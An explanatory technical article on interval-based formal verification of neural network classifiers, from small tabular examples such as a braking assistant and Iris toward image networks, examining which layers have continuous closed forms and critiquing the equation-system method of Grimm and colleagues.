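# Interval-based verification of neural networks: from tabular data to images, and what the closed-form activation requirement rules out

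## What does it mean to verify a network over intervals?

Neural network verification mathematically proves how a trained network behaves on every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. It grew out of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves programs correct, and matters most where a wrong output could hurt someone, as in driver assistance or aircraft collision avoidance. In interval-based verification, a list of ranges defines the set of inputs. For example, an engineer might ask whether a braking assistant chooses "do nothing" at every speed from 50 to 60 and every distance from 150 to 200. In *A numerical verification method for multi-class feed-forward neural networks*, Grimm, Tollner and colleagues (2024) examine this question for a small network by rewriting the network as a system of equations for a nonlinear solver. All their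 examples use tables with a handful of columns, and they would like to treat images next.

### Network, box and margin

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes a layer as f(Ax + b). The layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix A, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function f to the result. The multiplication and addition together form an affine map. Without activations, the chain would collapse into a single affine map, so activations let a network compute functions that aren't affine. The most common activation is ReLU, defined as max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Many classifiers then turn the scores into probabilities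 with softmax, which preserves their order, so a proof about the predicted class can use the scores directly.

A toy network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two classes, A and B, is enough to show every idea in this section:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1.2)
- h₂ = ReLU(1.2 − 2x₁ − x₂)
- score of A = h₁ + h₂
- score of B = 0.1

B's score is constant only to keep the arithmetic short. At the input (0.8, 0.7), the first neuron outputs 1.1 and the second outputs 0, so A scores higher than B, 1.1 to 0.1.

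A box is a set of inputs defined by one interval for each input variable, such as 0.7 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.9 and 0.6 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.8. The specification is the statement to be proved, here that every input in the box gets class A. The margin is the score of the expected class minus the score of a rival, here h₁ + h₂ − 0.1, and the specification holds if the margin stays positive over the whole box. With more classes there is one margin per rival, so a classifier for the ten digits has nine margins, which must all stay positive.

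Within this box, 2x₁ + x₂ is never below 2.0, so the first neuron always outputs at least 0.8 and the second always outputs 0. The margin is therefore at least 0.7 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box, which we can prove without running the network on any of them.

### Why test points cannot prove it

If we widen the box so that both inputs range from 0 to 1, the margin is 1.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 1.7 at the four corners and 0.2 at the centre, so the network classifies all five points correctly. But at (0.4, 0.4) both neurons output 0, the margin is −0.1, and the network classifies the input as B. The misclassified inputs form a thin diagonal strip covering a tenth of the box.

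More tests would probably have found that strip. But if the score of B were lowered from 0.1 to 0.001, the strip would shrink to a thousandth of the box. A thousand random test points would all miss it with a probability of about 37 per cent, and the test log would then look the same as for a network with no strip. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also notes that good results on a large sample do not guarantee that a real network will behave well on new inputs. A regular grid does no better, because it always leaves gaps between its points, and the number of points grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten values per input make 100 points for two inputs, 10,000 for four, and 10 to the power 784 for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit.

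Let m* be the smallest margin anywhere in the box. The margin at any single input is at least m*, so testing an input gives an upper bound on m*. If that bound is negative, the input is a counterexample and the specification is false. If it is positive, the margin may still be negative elsewhere in the box. Proving the specification therefore requires a positive lower bound on m*.

*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) sets up verification as this minimisation and works on both bounds at once. For the upper bound, researchers often use an adversarial attack, a search that follows the slope of the network towards inputs with a low margin. Li and colleagues stress that attacks are local. The search can settle at a point whose margin is lower than its neighbours' but far above the lowest in the box, so failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

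A lower bound can also be too low to be useful. Neither ReLU in the toy network can output a negative number, so the margin is at least −0.1 for every input. This bound holds on the small box, where the smallest margin is 0.7, but it doesn't show that the margin is positive there. Much of the effort in verification goes into raising such bounds above zero.

A lower bound on the margin can be found by bounding each score separately, as in an example from Grimm and colleagues. On artificial data with two features, their box was 1.0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1.5 and −1.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ −1.0, and the expected class was class 2. The solver returned 1.4339 as the smallest score of class 2 in the box and 1.3732 as the largest score of any rival, so the margin is at least 0.0607. It may well be larger, since the two extremes can occur at different inputs. The argument holds only if 1.4339 really is the smallest score in the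 box. A solver that stopped early would have returned the score at some ordinary point, which is an upper bound on the minimum, and the proof needs a lower bound.

### Sound and complete

A verification method is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true specification in its scope and refutes every false one. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound but useless. A tester that declares success after a thousand points pass is unsound. Many practical tools are sound but incomplete. They compute a guaranteed lower bound, report a proof when the bound is positive, and otherwise leave the case open.

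A verification method that is sound in theory can become unsound when implemented, because computers round the results of floating-point calculations. According to *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, many existing tools handle floating-point numbers incorrectly and could wrongly conclude that a network is safe.

The field's annual contest penalises errors of this kind heavily. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. Earlier editions let a counterexample miss the constraints by a small tolerance, so a proof and a refutation of the same specification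 could in principle both count as correct. Since 2026 the input must lie exactly inside the box, and a counterexample whose output meets the constraints only within a tolerance can no longer overturn another tool's proof.

### From table rows to pictures

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three per pixel in colour. Its first layers are usually convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, say three by three, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights, adds up the products and adds a bias. The result is an array of numbers that are large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as an edge. Bollig treats a convolution as an ordinary layer in which most weights are zero and the rest are shared between neurons, and therefore as another affine map.

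An activation, usually ReLU, then acts on each number separately. Pooling shrinks the array by replacing each small window with its largest value (max pooling) or its mean (average pooling). After several such rounds, one or more ordinary layers turn the result into class scores. The definitions of box, specification and margin therefore apply to images unchanged, with one interval per pixel value, although it is harder to decide what such an interval should represent in practice.

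The scale does change. The tabular examples of Grimm and colleagues have two features, or four for Iris, a classic small dataset of petal and sepal measurements. Images from standard collections have many more inputs: a handwritten digit from MNIST has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The table compares the braking networks with some of the competition's benchmarks.

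| Network | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Braking assistant (Grimm and colleagues) | 2 | 53 or 61 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance (Ladner and colleagues) | 5 | 13,000 |
| CORA image classifiers (Ladner and colleagues) | 784 and 3,072 | 575,000 and 1.1 million |
| VGG16, photographs (Ladner and colleagues) | 150,528 | 138 million |

The number of inputs is only a rough guide to how hard verification is, since a box may fix most of them. Some of the VGG16 specifications let a single pixel vary, and others let all 150,528 inputs vary.

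### How hard is the exact problem?

Each ReLU has two linear pieces. If we fix which piece applies at every ReLU, the network is affine on the inputs that match that choice, and linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can find the smallest margin among them. The difficulty is the number of combinations. A network with 40 ReLU neurons, the number of hidden neurons in the toy-data network of Grimm and colleagues, has up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion.

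Nobody knows a general way around this, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. Guy Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that the exact problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, which places it among a large family of problems that all have fast algorithms if any one of them does. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and closed them. The core of the argument, in the version Bollig presents, is a translation of logic puzzles into networks. Each true-or-false variable of the puzzle becomes an input r. The expression ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5 equals zero only when r is 0 or 1, so demanding that it be zero forces a clean yes or no. A clause such as "at least one of these three is true" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃), which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. Adding up the clauses gives the network's output.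 An input that reaches the full count solves the puzzle, so a fast exact verifier for all ReLU networks would also be a fast solver for all such puzzles. (Strictly, it is the search for a counterexample that is NP-complete. Proving that none exists is the mirror-image problem, which theorists call coNP-complete.)

Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for networks with four inputs and layers four neurons wide, provided the networks may be deep. Verification is therefore hard in the worst case even for data with as few columns as the Iris table.

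NP-completeness is a worst-case result. Unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly, no exact method is fast on all ReLU networks and all boxes, but a particular network and box may still be easy to verify. In the toy example, the box was small enough that the intervals alone settled which piece applied at both ReLUs, leaving no combinations to try. Sälzer and Lange show more generally that the problem is solvable in polynomial time when the number of piecewise-linear neurons stays below a fixed limit. The theorem also doesn't restrict methods that are sound but incomplete, since they may answer "unknown" when a case gets too hard. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes both the NP-hardness of the general problem and the rapid recent gains in what verifiers can handle.

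Smooth activations lack the kink in ReLU, but they do not remove the difficulty of verification. Bollig considers a broad language of specifications, well beyond boxes and margins. An algorithm can decide every statement in that language for ReLU networks. If the networks may also use sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, deciding these statements is equivalent to a problem that Alfred Tarski posed about the exponential function, and no one knows whether any algorithm can solve it.

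Grimm and colleagues attribute their method's not yet reaching images to its main assumption, that every activation has a continuous closed form. This means a single formula, built from standard continuous functions without case distinctions, that a nonlinear solver can accept. They think this requirement limits the use of standard image-processing techniques such as convolutional networks. But moving from the braking assistant to a photograph also changes the kinds of layer, multiplies the number of equations by many thousands, and requires a solver to find the true minimum of a far larger problem. The obstacle could therefore be the activation functions, the size of the problem or the solver.

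## How does verification by nonlinear equations work on tabular data?

The equation-system method writes a trained network as a list of equations and uses a general-purpose nonlinear solver to search for its extreme outputs. Tollner, Ziyu and colleagues (2024) developed it for two-class networks in *Demonstrating a new evaluation method on ReLU based Neural Networks*. Grimm and colleagues extended it to any number of classes. The two teams share two members, and the extension was published a few months before the paper it builds on.

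### Two equations per neuron

Every neuron has an input, which is the weighted sum arriving from the previous layer, and an output, which is the value after activation. The method treats both as unknowns and ties them together with one linear equation and one activation equation. For the small network with classes A and B, the system is:

- a₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.2
- h₁ = ReLU(a₁)
- a₂ = 1.2 − 2x₁ − x₂
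- h₂ = ReLU(a₂)
- score of A = h₁ + h₂

The box adds a lower and an upper limit for each input, here 0.7 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.9 and 0.6 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.8. Once x₁ and x₂ have values, the equations determine all the other values, so in effect the solver searches the box. A's score ranges from 0.8 at (0.7, 0.6) to 1.4 at (0.9, 0.8), so it stays well above B's constant score of 0.1.

The closed-form requirement applies to the activation equation. Solvers for continuous problems require a formula, so Grimm and colleagues accept only activations that they can write as one. They replace ReLU with a single expression that has the same values, which they call mReLU. Their other choice is Swish, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero before it rises. Swish is neither piecewise linear nor monotone, and some efficient verification methods need one of those properties. The main attractions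 of the equation-system method are that it needs neither property and that it works on the network itself rather than a simplified model.

In the two-class version, the last layer is a single neuron with a sigmoid activation, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose output lies between 0 and 1. An output below 0.5 means class 0, and anything else means class 1. The solver minimises this output over the box and then maximises it. If both results fall on the same side of 0.5, every input in the box gets the same class, and the engineer only has to check that it is the expected one. If they fall on opposite sides, the box contains inputs of both classes.

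If the solver finds the true minimum and maximum, this test always gives a definite answer. A continuous function on a closed, bounded box reaches both values, so if either is on the wrong side of 0.5, some input in the box produces it and is a counterexample.

Tollner and colleagues use what they call inverse logic for the same task. They look for combinations of input values that lead to an unexpected output, to identify the intervals in which users should not rely on the network. Their system contains inequalities as well as equations, and an inequality can express the unwanted output directly. For example, if class 0 is expected, one can add "output ≥ 0.5" and check whether any input in the box satisfies the whole system. Proving that no input does so proves that the network meets the specification.

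They tried this on two standard problems, with ReLU and sigmoid activations. One was the double moon, in which the network has to separate two crescents of points in a plane. Török (2022), in *Dataset of the double moon classification problem*, published a version with crescents of radius 10 and width 3, pushed into each other so that no straight line separates them, together with several networks that classify every point correctly. Perfect accuracy on the points still leaves open what a network does in the gaps between them, which is what an interval method can settle. (Török's files store a bias for every neuron. The linear equation that Grimm and colleagues print has no bias term, probably a slip of notation, but anyone who implements it must add the bias or the equations will describe a different network.)

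The other problem was Banknote Authentication, classifying banknotes as genuine or forged. The data came from photographs, but the network's input is only four summary numbers per note, so this data is tabular too.

Tollner and colleagues conclude from the two studies that the number of neurons and the dimension of the decision space significantly affect the complexity of the evaluation. Each extra neuron adds two equations, and each extra input adds a dimension for the solver to search. The number of equations grows in proportion to the size of the network, but the work of solving them can grow much faster, as one would expect from the hardness results for ReLU networks.

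### From two classes to several

With several classes, the last step is usually softmax, which divides eˢ for each score s by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. For a given input, the divisor is the same for every class and eˢ increases with s, so softmax preserves the order of the scores. Grimm and colleagues can therefore leave it out of the equations.

The network still has several outputs, whereas the two-class method had only one. The multi-class method therefore builds one system of equations per class, containing all the hidden neurons and that class's score. The solver minimises and maximises each score separately. The specification holds if the lowest score of the expected class is above the highest score of every other class. The method also checks a weaker kind of specification, that the network never predicts a particular class. To exclude a class, it looks for another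 class whose lowest score in the box is above the excluded class's highest score.

Their alternative to softmax keeps a single sigmoid output and divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bands, one per class. With five classes, an output up to 0.2 means class 0 and an output between 0.2 and 0.4 means class 1. They train the network by regression towards the middle of the correct class's band, which is 0.1 for class 0 and 0.3 for class 1. Verification then takes two solver runs, one to minimise the output and one to maximise it, whereas softmax with five classes takes ten. The expected class is certain if the minimum and maximum both lie inside its band. As in the two-class case, the test is exact when the solver finds the true extremes.

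The bands put the classes in a fixed order, though. If a continuous network assigns class 0 to one input and class 4 to another, its output must pass through the bands of classes 1, 2 and 3 somewhere on the line between the two inputs. This is harmless when the classes are levels of urgency, but it makes little sense for species of flower or objects in a photograph.

### A proof with a narrow gap

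For their first experiment, Grimm and colleagues generated 10,000 points with two features in three clusters and stretched the clusters with a matrix. They held back 20 per cent of the points for testing and 16 per cent for validation, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 Swish neurons. It misclassified three of the 2,000 test points, an accuracy of 99.85 per cent.

They then asked whether the network predicts class 2 throughout a box around part of that class's cluster. With 40 hidden neurons, each system has 80 equations plus one for the score. The solver returned these ranges:

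| Class | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (expected) | 1.4339 | 2.1518 |
| 1 | −0.9536 | 1.3732 |
| 0 | −5.9105 | −2.3626 |

Class 0 is never close, so the proof depends on the 0.0607 gap between classes 2 and 1. If the true minimum for class 2 were 1.37, the comparison would fail.

### Infinite scores for Iris

The second experiment used Iris, which has 150 flowers from three species. The hidden layers again had 20 neurons each. The network reached 93.3 per cent accuracy on a test set of 10 per cent of the flowers, or 14 out of 15. In the training data, petal length alone separates the species setosa from the other two. Grimm and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned this, so they chose a box typical of setosa:

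- sepal length from 4.5 to 5.0
- sepal width from 2.0 to 4.5
- petal length from 1.0 to 2.0
- petal width from 0 to 0.5

For setosa and versicolor, the solver returned minus infinity as the lowest score and plus infinity as the highest. For virginica, it returned −500,000 and 500,000. The paper correctly concludes that the solver found no minimum or maximum and that the network could not be verified. But it also calls this outcome "a very important conclusion" that helps in developing safer networks, and suggests that Iris may have too few samples to train a network that generalises safely, or that the test set may be too small to reveal the problem.

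The infinite values can't support any of that, because no input in the box can produce them. The network is continuous and the box is closed and bounded, so every score has a finite minimum and maximum, however well or badly the network was trained.

A rough calculation shows how far off the numbers are. Scaling brings each of the four measurements to roughly the range from 0 to 1, and Swish never outputs a value larger in magnitude than its input. Suppose no weight or bias exceeds 1 in magnitude. Then a neuron in the first hidden layer, with four inputs and a bias, outputs at most about 5. A neuron in the second layer, with 20 such inputs and a bias, outputs at most about 101, and a score is at most about 2,000. Larger weights raise this limit, but it stays finite for any finite weights. A score of 500,000 would require some weights above 6.

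Software can do the same calculation with the actual weights. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) carry a lower and an upper bound from layer to layer, which takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Their formulas are for activations that only increase, so Swish needs an extra step to allow for its dip to about −0.28. The resulting bounds may be too loose to prove anything about setosa, but they would be finite.

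Grimm and colleagues do not say why the solver failed. The exponential in Swish may have overflowed, or the solver may have returned infinity because it had not yet proved any finite bound. The round, symmetric values for virginica look more like a numerical limit than network scores. In any of these cases, the correct verdict is "unknown". This run is not evidence that the network misclassifies anything in the box, though it may well do so, and fifteen test flowers are very few.

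The failure fits what Tollner and colleagues found about dimension. The hidden layers were the same size as in the toy example, but the solver succeeded there with two inputs and failed on Iris, which has four. One failed run is weak support, however, because the two networks also differ in their weights and data scaling.

### The braking assistant

The third experiment is the closest to an application. The network receives a car's speed and its distance from a standing obstacle, and chooses one of five actions: do nothing, warn, preload the brakes, brake, or prepare for a crash. Grimm and colleagues generated the correct answers from the formula for stopping distance, 1.5v + v²/(2a), where v is the car's speed, a is its deceleration, and 1.5 seconds is the driver's reaction time. They took 7.85 m/s² as the maximum deceleration and considered braking at 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of it.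 The weakest level that stops the car in time determines the correct action. If none does, the correct action is to prepare for a crash.

They trained networks of both designs on 100,000 such examples. The softmax version has two hidden layers and 53 parameters. The sigmoid version has 61 parameters and four hidden layers, which make up for its smaller output layer. On the test data, the softmax networks were right in 96.9 per cent of cases with ReLU and 96.7 per cent with Swish. The sigmoid networks were right in 92.0 per cent with ReLU and 95.4 per cent with Swish.

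The first box covers speeds from 50 to 60 and distances from 150 to 200, where the network should do nothing. The formula gives the same result if the speeds are in kilometres per hour, because even at 60 km/h, a car braking at a quarter of full strength stops within about 96 metres.

The sigmoid network passed at once. Its output stayed between 0.1186 and 0.1449, well inside the band from 0 to 0.2. For the softmax network, the solver's ranges ruled out the three most urgent classes, but the highest score for "warn" was above the lowest score for "do nothing". Grimm and colleagues then cut the box into three by distance and repeated the comparison in each part:

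| Distance | Lowest score of "do nothing" | Highest score of "warn" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 to 200 (whole box) | 49.3254 | 58.3571 | −9.0317 |
| 150 to 160 | 49.3254 | 44.9161 | 4.4093 |
| 160 to 170 | 54.2292 | 48.3080 | 5.9212 |
| 170 to 200 | 59.0736 | 58.3571 | 0.7165 |

The difference is positive in every part, so the network does nothing throughout the original box, as it should. The first comparison failed to show this even though it was true.

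### Separate extremes and the margin

Both scores rise with distance, so within the box "do nothing" scores lowest when the car is 150 metres from the obstacle, and "warn" scores highest when it is 200 metres away. The comparison therefore uses two scores that no single input can produce together.

The same table shows how much this loosens the bounds. An input at exactly 160 metres belongs to two of the parts, so the bounds of both apply to it. Its score for "do nothing" is at least 54.2292 and its score for "warn" is at most 44.9161, so the margin is at least 9.3. The comparison over the whole box, which includes that input, gave −9.0.

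Bounding each class's score separately can greatly underestimate the margin between classes when their scores move together. For example, let a network have one input x between 0 and 1, and let the scores be 10x + 1 for class A and 10x for class B. A wins by exactly 1 at every input. But A's lowest score is 1, at x = 0, and B's highest is 10, at x = 1, so subtracting these extremes gives a lower bound of −9 on A's margin. Both extremes are exact and the bound is valid, but it is too low to show that A always wins.

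The remedy is to minimise the margin itself, which is the expected class's score minus a rival's. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a continuous classifier, the expected class wins everywhere in the box if and only if its minimum margin over each rival is above zero. Exact bounds on the separate scores do not always settle whether it wins.

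This change is easy to make in the equation-system method. Each score is a weighted sum of the last hidden outputs plus a bias, so subtracting the weights and biases gives the difference between two scores as another such sum. One equation for the margin replaces the equation for the score, and the rest of the system stays the same. In the small example, 10x + 1 − 10x reduces to 1 before the solver starts. Gowal and colleagues do the same in their interval method by merging the specification with the last linear layer, which gives a tighter bound than bounding the scores separately. The change also saves computation, since five classes need four minimisations, one per rival, while Grimm and colleagues run ten optimisations.

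They describe choosing a suitable interval as a challenge, especially for softmax networks, and advise smaller boxes when the scores vary widely. Smaller boxes help because the scores vary less within each one. But halving every input interval produces 4 boxes for two inputs and 16 for four, and the number doubles with each additional input.

They also observed that "do nothing" clearly dominates once softmax is applied, even though the ranges of the scores overlap. With two classes, the softmax probability of the expected class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which depends only on the margin m. In the example with scores 10x + 1 and 10x, the probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27 at every input, so comparing their separate extremes would have shown that the first class always wins. Dropping softmax doesn't change which class wins at a given input, but it loses this advantage when one compares extremes from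 different inputs. With three or more classes, the ranges of the probabilities can overlap even when the same class always wins, so the margin is still the safer quantity to bound.

The second braking box has a similar problem. It covers speeds from 60 to 80 and distances from 20 to 60, where doing nothing would be dangerous, so the specification is that the network never chooses it. The sigmoid output ranged from 0.3893 to 0.9275, always above 0.2, which proves the specification for that network. For the softmax network, the score for "do nothing" reached −2.1213, and no other class stayed above that value throughout the box. The highest minimum among the other classes was −6.9890, for "preload the brakes".

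The solver's ranges do not show that "do nothing" is a possible outcome in this box, although Grimm and colleagues infer that it is. Because this outcome is barely visible in their plot of the predictions, they take the result as a sign that formal methods are superior to graphs. Their test excludes "do nothing" only if one particular class beats it everywhere in the box, whereas the specification only needs some class to beat it at each input. The box runs from a distant obstacle to a near-certain crash, so different classes should win in different places, and a safe network could fail the test. An input at which "do nothing" has the highest score would prove that the network can choose it, but the solver's ranges do not provide one.

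The inverse logic of Tollner and colleagues suits this case better. One would add four inequalities stating that "do nothing" scores at least as high as each of the other options, then use the solver to search for an input that satisfies them all. Any input it finds is a counterexample, and if it proves that none exists, the network never selects "do nothing".

### An unnamed solver

All of these results assume that the solver finds the true extremes. A global optimiser guarantees the best value in the whole box, but a local solver can stop short of it and so lead to a false proof. Grimm and colleagues don't name their solver or say which kind it is, so readers can't judge how reliable the positive results are.

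The braking figures pass a modest check. The lowest value over the whole box must equal the lowest value across its three parts, and the same holds for the highest. For "do nothing" and "warn", all four values agree to the fourth decimal. This would be unlikely if the solver were stopping at arbitrary points, but it isn't a guarantee, because a local solver could miss the same point both times. These problems are also easy, with two inputs and scores that change almost evenly with distance. The toy example has a margin of only 0.0607 and no such check.

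Grimm and colleagues plan to test the method on real-world data and more sophisticated networks, find better ways of choosing and refining the boxes, and extend the method to other types of data, such as images. They expect the closed-form requirement to hinder the extension to images because it "limits the use of off-the-shelf techniques for image processing", but they do not say which part of a convolutional network violates it. The convolution itself does not, because it is an affine map and so fits their linear equation.

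## Which image-network layers lack a continuous closed form?

The two papers on the equation-system method state the requirement on activation functions inconsistently. Tollner and colleagues build their equations on "arbitrary continuous activation functions". Grimm and colleagues first assume that every layer has a continuously differentiable activation, then ask for a closed function that solvers for continuous problems can handle, and finally require a continuous closed form. A layer can meet one of these conditions and fail another, so it matters which one the solver needs.

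### Four properties

A function is continuous if its graph has no jumps. It is continuously differentiable if it also has a slope at every point and that slope doesn't jump, which rules out kinks. It has a single formula if one expression, without case distinctions, gives its value at every input. It is piecewise linear if its graph consists of straight pieces.

| Layer | Continuous | Continuously differentiable | Single formula | Piecewise linear |
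|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | yes | yes | yes | yes, one piece |
| Batch normalisation at inference | yes | yes | yes | yes, one piece |
| Average pooling | yes | yes | yes | yes, one piece |
| ReLU | yes | no | yes, with a root | yes |
| Max pooling | yes | no | yes, with several roots | yes |
| Swish | yes | yes | yes | no |
| tanh | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Softmax | yes | yes | yes | no |
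| Sign | no | no | no | flat pieces with a jump |
| Rounding | no | no | no | flat pieces with many jumps |

The entries in the formula column depend partly on which functions count as standard. ReLU is max(0, x), so a solver that accepts max needs no further formula for it. Sign and rounding are discontinuous, so no combination of continuous functions can equal them, because combining continuous functions always gives another continuous function. The expression x/√(x²) matches the sign function everywhere except at zero. It is −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x, but at zero it is 0/0.

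The formula must also be correct. The tanh formula is (1 − e⁻²ˣ)/(1 + e⁻²ˣ). Grimm and colleagues omit both factors of 2, which gives tanh(x/2), so anyone who copied their version into the equations would verify a different network.

### Convolution as a matrix

A two-by-two grid of weights, w₁ to w₄, fits into a three-by-three-pixel picture in four positions, so the convolution has four outputs. With the pixels numbered p₁ to p₉ row by row, each output is one row of the following matrix multiplied by the pixels, plus a bias.

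| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p₅ | p₆ | p₇ | p₈ | p₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | w₁ | w₂ | 0 | w₃ | w₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| top right | 0 | w₁ | w₂ | 0 | w₃ | w₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | w₁ | w₂ | 0 | w₃ | w₄ | 0 |
| bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | w₁ | w₂ | 0 | w₃ | w₄ |

The top-left output, for example, is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₄ + w₄p₅ plus the bias. The weights repeat from row to row, but they are constants after training, so the repetition does not affect the equations. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) gives the next larger case, a 3×3 grid of weights on a 4×4-pixel image. The matrix has 4 rows and 16 columns, and the nine weights fill 36 of its 64 entries.

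Convolutions in practice have several channels, often add a border of zeros around the picture, and may move the grid by more than one pixel per step. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) gives the matrix for this general case. A second matrix adds the border by copying the pixels into a larger picture, and multiplying the two gives a single matrix. Average pooling over two-by-two windows is also a matrix multiplication, with an entry of 1/4 for each pixel in a window.

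Zhang and Xu note that batch normalisation converts similarly. During training, this layer subtracts the mean of the current batch of examples, divides by the batch's standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. At inference, all four values are constants, so the layer is an affine map.

Such matrices become very large when written out in full. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a convolution with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values, whose matrix can have 65,536 rows and as many columns. With a three-by-three grid, the convolution has only 36,864 separate weights. The matrix's size is a burden for software, but it doesn't affect whether the layer has a closed form.

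### ReLU with a square root

Grimm and colleagues replace ReLU with mReLU(x) = (√(x²) + x)/2. Since √(x²) is the absolute value of x, this gives (x + x)/2 = x for positive x and (−x + x)/2 = 0 for negative x. The formula is exact, although they call it an approximation, so a proof about the rewritten network holds for the original.

They also describe mReLU as continuously differentiable, in contrast to ReLU. That can't be right, because the two functions have the same values everywhere and therefore the same slopes. The derivative of the mReLU formula is (x/√(x²) + 1)/2, which is 0 for negative x, 1 for positive x and undefined (0/0) at zero, so mReLU has the same kink as ReLU.

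*Squareplus* (2021) defines the activation function (x + √(x² + b))/2, which is smooth but lies slightly above ReLU for any positive b. Setting b = 0 gives ReLU itself, including the kink, so no value of b makes the function both smooth and equal to ReLU.

Many nonlinear solvers use derivatives to choose a search direction and to decide when to stop, although Grimm and colleagues argue that the derivative matters only for training. GAMS, a system for writing optimisation problems and passing them to solvers, has a separate model type for problems that contain abs, min or max, because the derivatives of these functions jump. GAMS's *Good NLP Formulations* warns that such problems can lead to poor performance and even wrong solutions. Writing √(x²) instead of abs(x) would probably allow a model to pass the check on its type, but the derivative would still jump at zero.

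One of these solvers is CONOPT, which GAMS describes as designed for smooth functions. On a model with kinks, it runs its usual algorithm, which looks for a point that satisfies the standard first-order optimality conditions. In *KKT-Based Optimality Conditions for Neural Network Approximation*, Peiris, Sukhorukova and Ugon (2025) point out that for ReLU the gradients in these conditions are undefined at the kinks, and they restrict their results to smooth activations.

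A solver can often land exactly on a kink, because minimisation tends to lead there. In the small network with classes A and B, h₁ + h₂ equals |2x₁ + x₂ − 1.2|, so when both inputs range from 0 to 1, the margin is lowest where both ReLUs receive zero. More generally, a piecewise-linear margin has a lowest point either at a corner of the box or on a kink.

Some solvers can handle kinks, though. Tollner and colleagues applied their method to small ReLU networks. Some solvers work with whole intervals instead of following slopes from point to point. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* notes that these solvers can represent piecewise-linear functions without the extra yes-or-no variables that conventional mixed-integer models need.

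### Max pooling with three square roots

The larger of two numbers is their midpoint plus half the distance between them:

max(a, b) = (a + b + √((a − b)²))/2

Setting b to zero gives mReLU. For a pooling window with four values a, b, c and d, one can find the larger value of each pair and then compare the two winners:

- u = (a + b + √((a − b)²))/2
- v = (c + d + √((c − d)²))/2
- largest value = (u + v + √((u − v)²))/2

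If the window contains 3, 7, 5 and 2, then u = (10 + 4)/2 = 7, v = (7 + 3)/2 = 5, and the result is (12 + 2)/2 = 7. A window of k values takes k − 1 such steps, so a three-by-three window takes eight. Max pooling therefore has an exact continuous closed form, like ReLU.

Max pooling doesn't immediately fit the scheme of two equations per neuron, because each activation in that scheme takes a single number. But max(a, b) equals b + ReLU(a − b), which needs only weighted sums and ReLU, though it adds neurons and layers. *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret, 2022) studies a class of ReLU approximations to max pooling and finds that a very small error requires an exponentially complex approximation. That result doesn't cover the pairwise comparison above, which is exact and stays small because it can use additional layers.

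Max pooling has a kink wherever the two largest values in a window are equal. Such ties are not rare, because pooling often follows ReLU, and all four neurons in a window can output zero. Every square root in the formula is then at its kink.

For problems of this kind, GAMS and Peiris and colleagues both describe a standard way to remove a maximum, which is to replace max(a, b) with a new variable t and require t ≥ a and t ≥ b. These conditions are smooth, and if the solver is minimising t, then t equals the larger value at the solution. In a network, however, the pooled value may enter the margin with a negative weight. Minimising the margin then pushes t upwards without limit, and the solver returns minus infinity, a valid but useless lower bound. Complementarity constraints, which force t to equal a or b, would prevent this.

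### The price of smoothing

The other remedy is to round off ReLU's kink. GAMS's *Smooth approximations for MAX(X,0) and MIN(X,0)* gives a formula from Ignacio Grossmann of Carnegie Mellon University, (x + √(x² + ε²))/2, with a small positive ε. This is squareplus with b = ε². It exceeds ReLU by (√(x² + ε²) − |x|)/2, which is ε/2 at zero and shrinks on both sides. Subtracting ε/2 makes the formula exact at zero and too low elsewhere, by less than ε/2, so ReLU always lies between the two versions.

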